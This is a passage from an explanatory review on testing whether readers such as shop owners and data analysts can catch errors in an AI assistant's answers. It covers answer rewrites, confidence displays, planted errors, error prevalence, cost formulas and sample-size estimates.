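Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the justifications of three small models without changing the answers. One rewrite put the reasoning into numbered steps, another made it more formal and precise, and a third made it shorter. On school maths, all three lowered v_bal for every model, by 0.015 to 0.080. On the other question sets, the changes ranged from −0.017 to +0.043.

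This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose interactive formats helped students find the faulty step. But those formats changed the layout as well as the wording, and a better layout may help people who lose track more than it helps a model. Numbered steps may also help people reading a long text, even if they don't help a model.

Expressing uncertainty in low-confidence answers also did little. Zhu and colleagues ranked each model's answers by its confidence, rewrote the least confident ones to express uncertainty, and varied how many they rewrote. If confidence had separated right answers from wrong ones, rewriting only some of the answers should have worked best. Rewriting all or none usually worked best instead, and the gain was typically below 0.02.

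The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues supports the same conclusion for human readers. It showed people no confidence information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each part of the argument, or a colour for each word. Their accuracy was 65.7%, 61.7%, 64.6% and 64.8% respectively, with no significant differences. Colouring the words also made people agree with the AI more often. However, Steyvers and colleagues found that matching an answer's wording to the model's internal confidence improved people's judgements. The difference probably depends on how well the model's confidence reflects its mistakes.

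Two other rewrites worked better because they added information. For maths, a model compared the solution with several other solutions to the same problem and marked where they disagreed. In the paint problem from the prover–verifier game, a solution that gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 would stand out next to others that give 2.875. Adding these comparisons raised v_bal for all three models on both sets of maths problems, by 0.024 to 0.083. It did not reliably help with factual questions, where several answers can repeat the same false claim.

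For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim, and a visible note marked any that it judged false or could not verify. The score rose by 0.026 to 0.086. When Llama 3.1 8B answered exam questions, the judges caught 51% of its wrong answers that had looked right, up from 29%.

Readers of such a note still have to trust the second model, and Zhu and colleagues did not test either rewrite on people. A developer with access to the stronger model might also do better by having it answer the question itself.

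### A test for a particular audience

A developer who wants to know whether the shop owner and the data analyst can check an assistant's answers has to test people like them. The test could go like this:

1. Recruit shop owners and data analysts, and measure what each of them can already judge.
2. Collect answers whose correctness is known, and make half of them wrong.
3. Prepare three versions of each answer, with the same conclusion but different checks: one fitted to the reader, one for everybody and one fitted to the other kind of reader.
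4. Give each person one version at random, along with the records and tools they would normally have.
5. Record how many wrong answers they accept, how many right answers they reject and how long they take.

Developers should measure readers' ability with a short trial rather than a self-rating. Zhu and colleagues used such a trial to exclude weaker readers, but a developer could use the scores to group readers by ability. The trial should score knowledge of the field and knowledge of the method separately.

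Averaging over all readers can hide opposite effects. Palod and colleagues asked readers how familiar each problem was, and compared showing the answer alone with also showing arguments for and against it. On problems that readers said they knew at once, they judged 80.0% correctly from the answer alone and 61.5% with the arguments. On problems they thought they could solve with more time, accuracy was higher with the arguments (64.0%) than without them (47.4%). These groups were small and depended on self-ratings, so the pattern needs a proper test.

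Good planted errors are hard to make. For *EduPanel*, the researchers changed 34 of an AI's scores for teaching videos by at least two points out of five. They then dropped eight of these errors because the experts had no clear consensus or because finding the error required knowledge from outside the video. For the shop owner, an error that takes outside knowledge to find may be the right kind, if the owner has that knowledge.

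The assistant also has to write the check while defending the wrong answer. If researchers change 15% to 25% after the assistant has written its explanation, the numbers no longer match and almost anyone can see the mistake. They could instead withhold the holiday dates from the assistant and let it explain the rise in sales itself. Including some errors that the assistant made unprompted would show whether the planted ones are realistic.

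### Why include a version for the wrong reader

If the fitted version does better than the common one, this could be because it suits the reader or because it is a better check for everyone. If the owner's list of weeks helps analysts as much as it helps owners, the developer should give everyone the list and stop guessing who is asking.

The wrong version also shows what a mistaken guess costs. Such guesses will happen, since Siyan and colleagues found that novices' questions can look more expert than those of experts. If *F*, *U* and *W* are the scores for the fitted, common and wrong versions, fitting is worthwhile only if the assistant misjudges less than this share of its users:

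(*F* − *U*) / (*F* − *W*)

If readers judge 80% of answers correctly with the fitted version, 72% with the common one and 60% with the wrong one, choosing a version for each reader helps only when the assistant chooses wrongly less than 8/20, or 40%, of the time. If the common version scores 79%, that limit falls to 5%, and an assistant that guesses from people's wording would probably do more harm than good.

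Error detection with and without a fitted check has to be compared within each group of readers, because experts who catch most errors with the check might have caught them without it. Siyan and colleagues noticed that experts used the study's assistant mainly to confirm what they already thought and often recognised its false claims.

### What to record

Readers should be able to accept an answer, reject it, or say "I can't tell." An owner who says this about a regression table has recognised that they need help, which is much better than accepting a table they can't check. The researchers should report "I can't tell" responses separately, because counting them as rejections would make a useless check look good at catching errors.

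In these tests, people's actions matter more than their doubts. The experts who tested EduPanel agreed less with the planted errors than with its correct scores, and their ratings separated the two fairly well (an AUC of 0.77), but this hardly affected how often they revised their own scores. Time is also hard to interpret, since people may be quicker because a check is easy or because they skipped it. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a score for each part of the argument opened fewer links and searched less, but were about as accurate as the others.

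When people will correct the work themselves, as with code, it is also useful to measure how long the repairs take. The developer should also report how often the assistant's answers were right before anyone planted errors in them, in case making the answers easier to check has made them less accurate.

Giving both kinds of mistake equal weight, as v_bal does, suits a general comparison but not every decision. If an answer is wrong with probability *w*, the average cost of using it is

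*w* × *a* × *L* + (1 − *w*) × *r* × *K* + *t*

where *a* is the share of wrong answers that people accept, *r* the share of right answers they reject, *L* and *K* the losses from these mistakes, and *t* the cost of the reader's time. Suppose *L* is $300, *K* is $50 and a minute costs 50 cents, with these invented results:

| | Common version | Fitted version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 30% |
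| Right answers rejected | 10% | 15% |
| Time | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Cost per answer if 20% are wrong | $41.00 | $26.00 |
| Cost per answer if 2% are wrong | $9.50 | $11.15 |

The fitted version is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it is worth using only when errors are common enough. When an assistant is right 98% of the time, the extra rejections and the extra two minutes outweigh the benefit of catching errors.

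### How often the answers should be wrong

Making half of the answers wrong gives the most information per reader, but it also keeps people alert. People are more likely to miss rare things, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In an experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and it is hard to reduce.

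In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a mock AI drew boxes to mark targets in an image. As it became more accurate, people did better overall but overlooked more of the boxes it had drawn around the wrong thing.

A test in which half the answers are wrong will overstate how well people catch errors in ordinary use, but it can still show which version works better. The developer should then test the best version with errors at their usual rate, in a session long enough for people to relax. This second test can give only a rough estimate of how often people catch errors, because at an error rate of 2%, 1,000 judgements would include only about 20 wrong answers.

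### How many readers it takes

The number of readers depends mostly on the size of the difference that the test has to detect. If the true shares of wrong answers accepted are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference gives approximately this many readers for each version:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² × [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] / *k*

Here *k* is the number of wrong answers that each person judges, and *ρ* is how strongly one person's judgements resemble each other. Four answers from one person tell the researchers less than one answer each from four people. With *k* = 4 and *ρ* = 0.2, the value that Villavicencio and colleagues assumed, the numbers are:

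| Wrong answers accepted with the two versions | Readers per version |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 32 |
| 40% and 30% | 142 |
| 40% and 35% | 588 |

Villavicencio and colleagues calculated that they needed 45 people in each of their four groups to detect a doubling of the odds, such as a rise from 33% to 50%. They recruited 275 people but excluded 83, mostly for failing attention checks or screening. A developer should therefore recruit many more people than the calculated number.

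The experiment by Palod and colleagues was smaller and leaves some questions open. It had 25 readers for each kind of explanation, and each reader judged four right and four wrong answers.

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
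| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Showing readers the arguments for and against an answer is promising, but Palod and colleagues' experiment was too small to confirm their conclusion that only this format helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. By the formula above, an experiment with 25 readers per group can reliably detect a difference of about 24 points in wrong answers accepted, and the largest difference in the table is 11. Readers who saw the full reasoning also had the same overall accuracy as those who saw the arguments for and against (60.4%). They accepted many more right answers than readers who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones.

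Finding out whether a version helps one group more than another can take far more people than finding out whether it helps on average. Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose a new check reduces the wrong answers accepted by 15 points among owners and 25 among analysts. The average reduction is 20 points, and the difference between the groups is 10. The difference is half as large as the average and its estimate is twice as uncertain, so detecting it equally reliably takes 4² = 16 times as many people, or 960 readers if 60 were enough for the average.

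A test with only enough readers to measure the average would have about a 10% chance of detecting the difference. If it did detect the difference, the estimate would typically be more than three times the true size, because only an exaggerated result would stand out from the noise.

But the two groups may differ more than this. If the check helps analysts by 40 points and owners not at all, detecting that difference takes no more readers than detecting the average effect. Comparing the fitted version with the wrong one also takes relatively few readers. If owners do better with the list and analysts with the script, both results count towards the same gap between fitted and wrong versions, so the researchers can combine the groups. With three versions, detecting a fall from 40% to 30% would take about 430 readers across the two groups, or 850 to detect it in each group separately.

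Both totals are larger than the average of about 309 participants in the studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed, and 20 of those 22 studies used lay people or crowdworkers. Shop owners and data analysts are harder to find and cost more. A developer with a small budget could use model judges to discard the weakest versions, then test the remaining two or three on people. About 30 readers per version would still be enough to detect a check that halves the number of wrong answers people accept. A check that does much less may not be worth the trouble of finding out who is asking.
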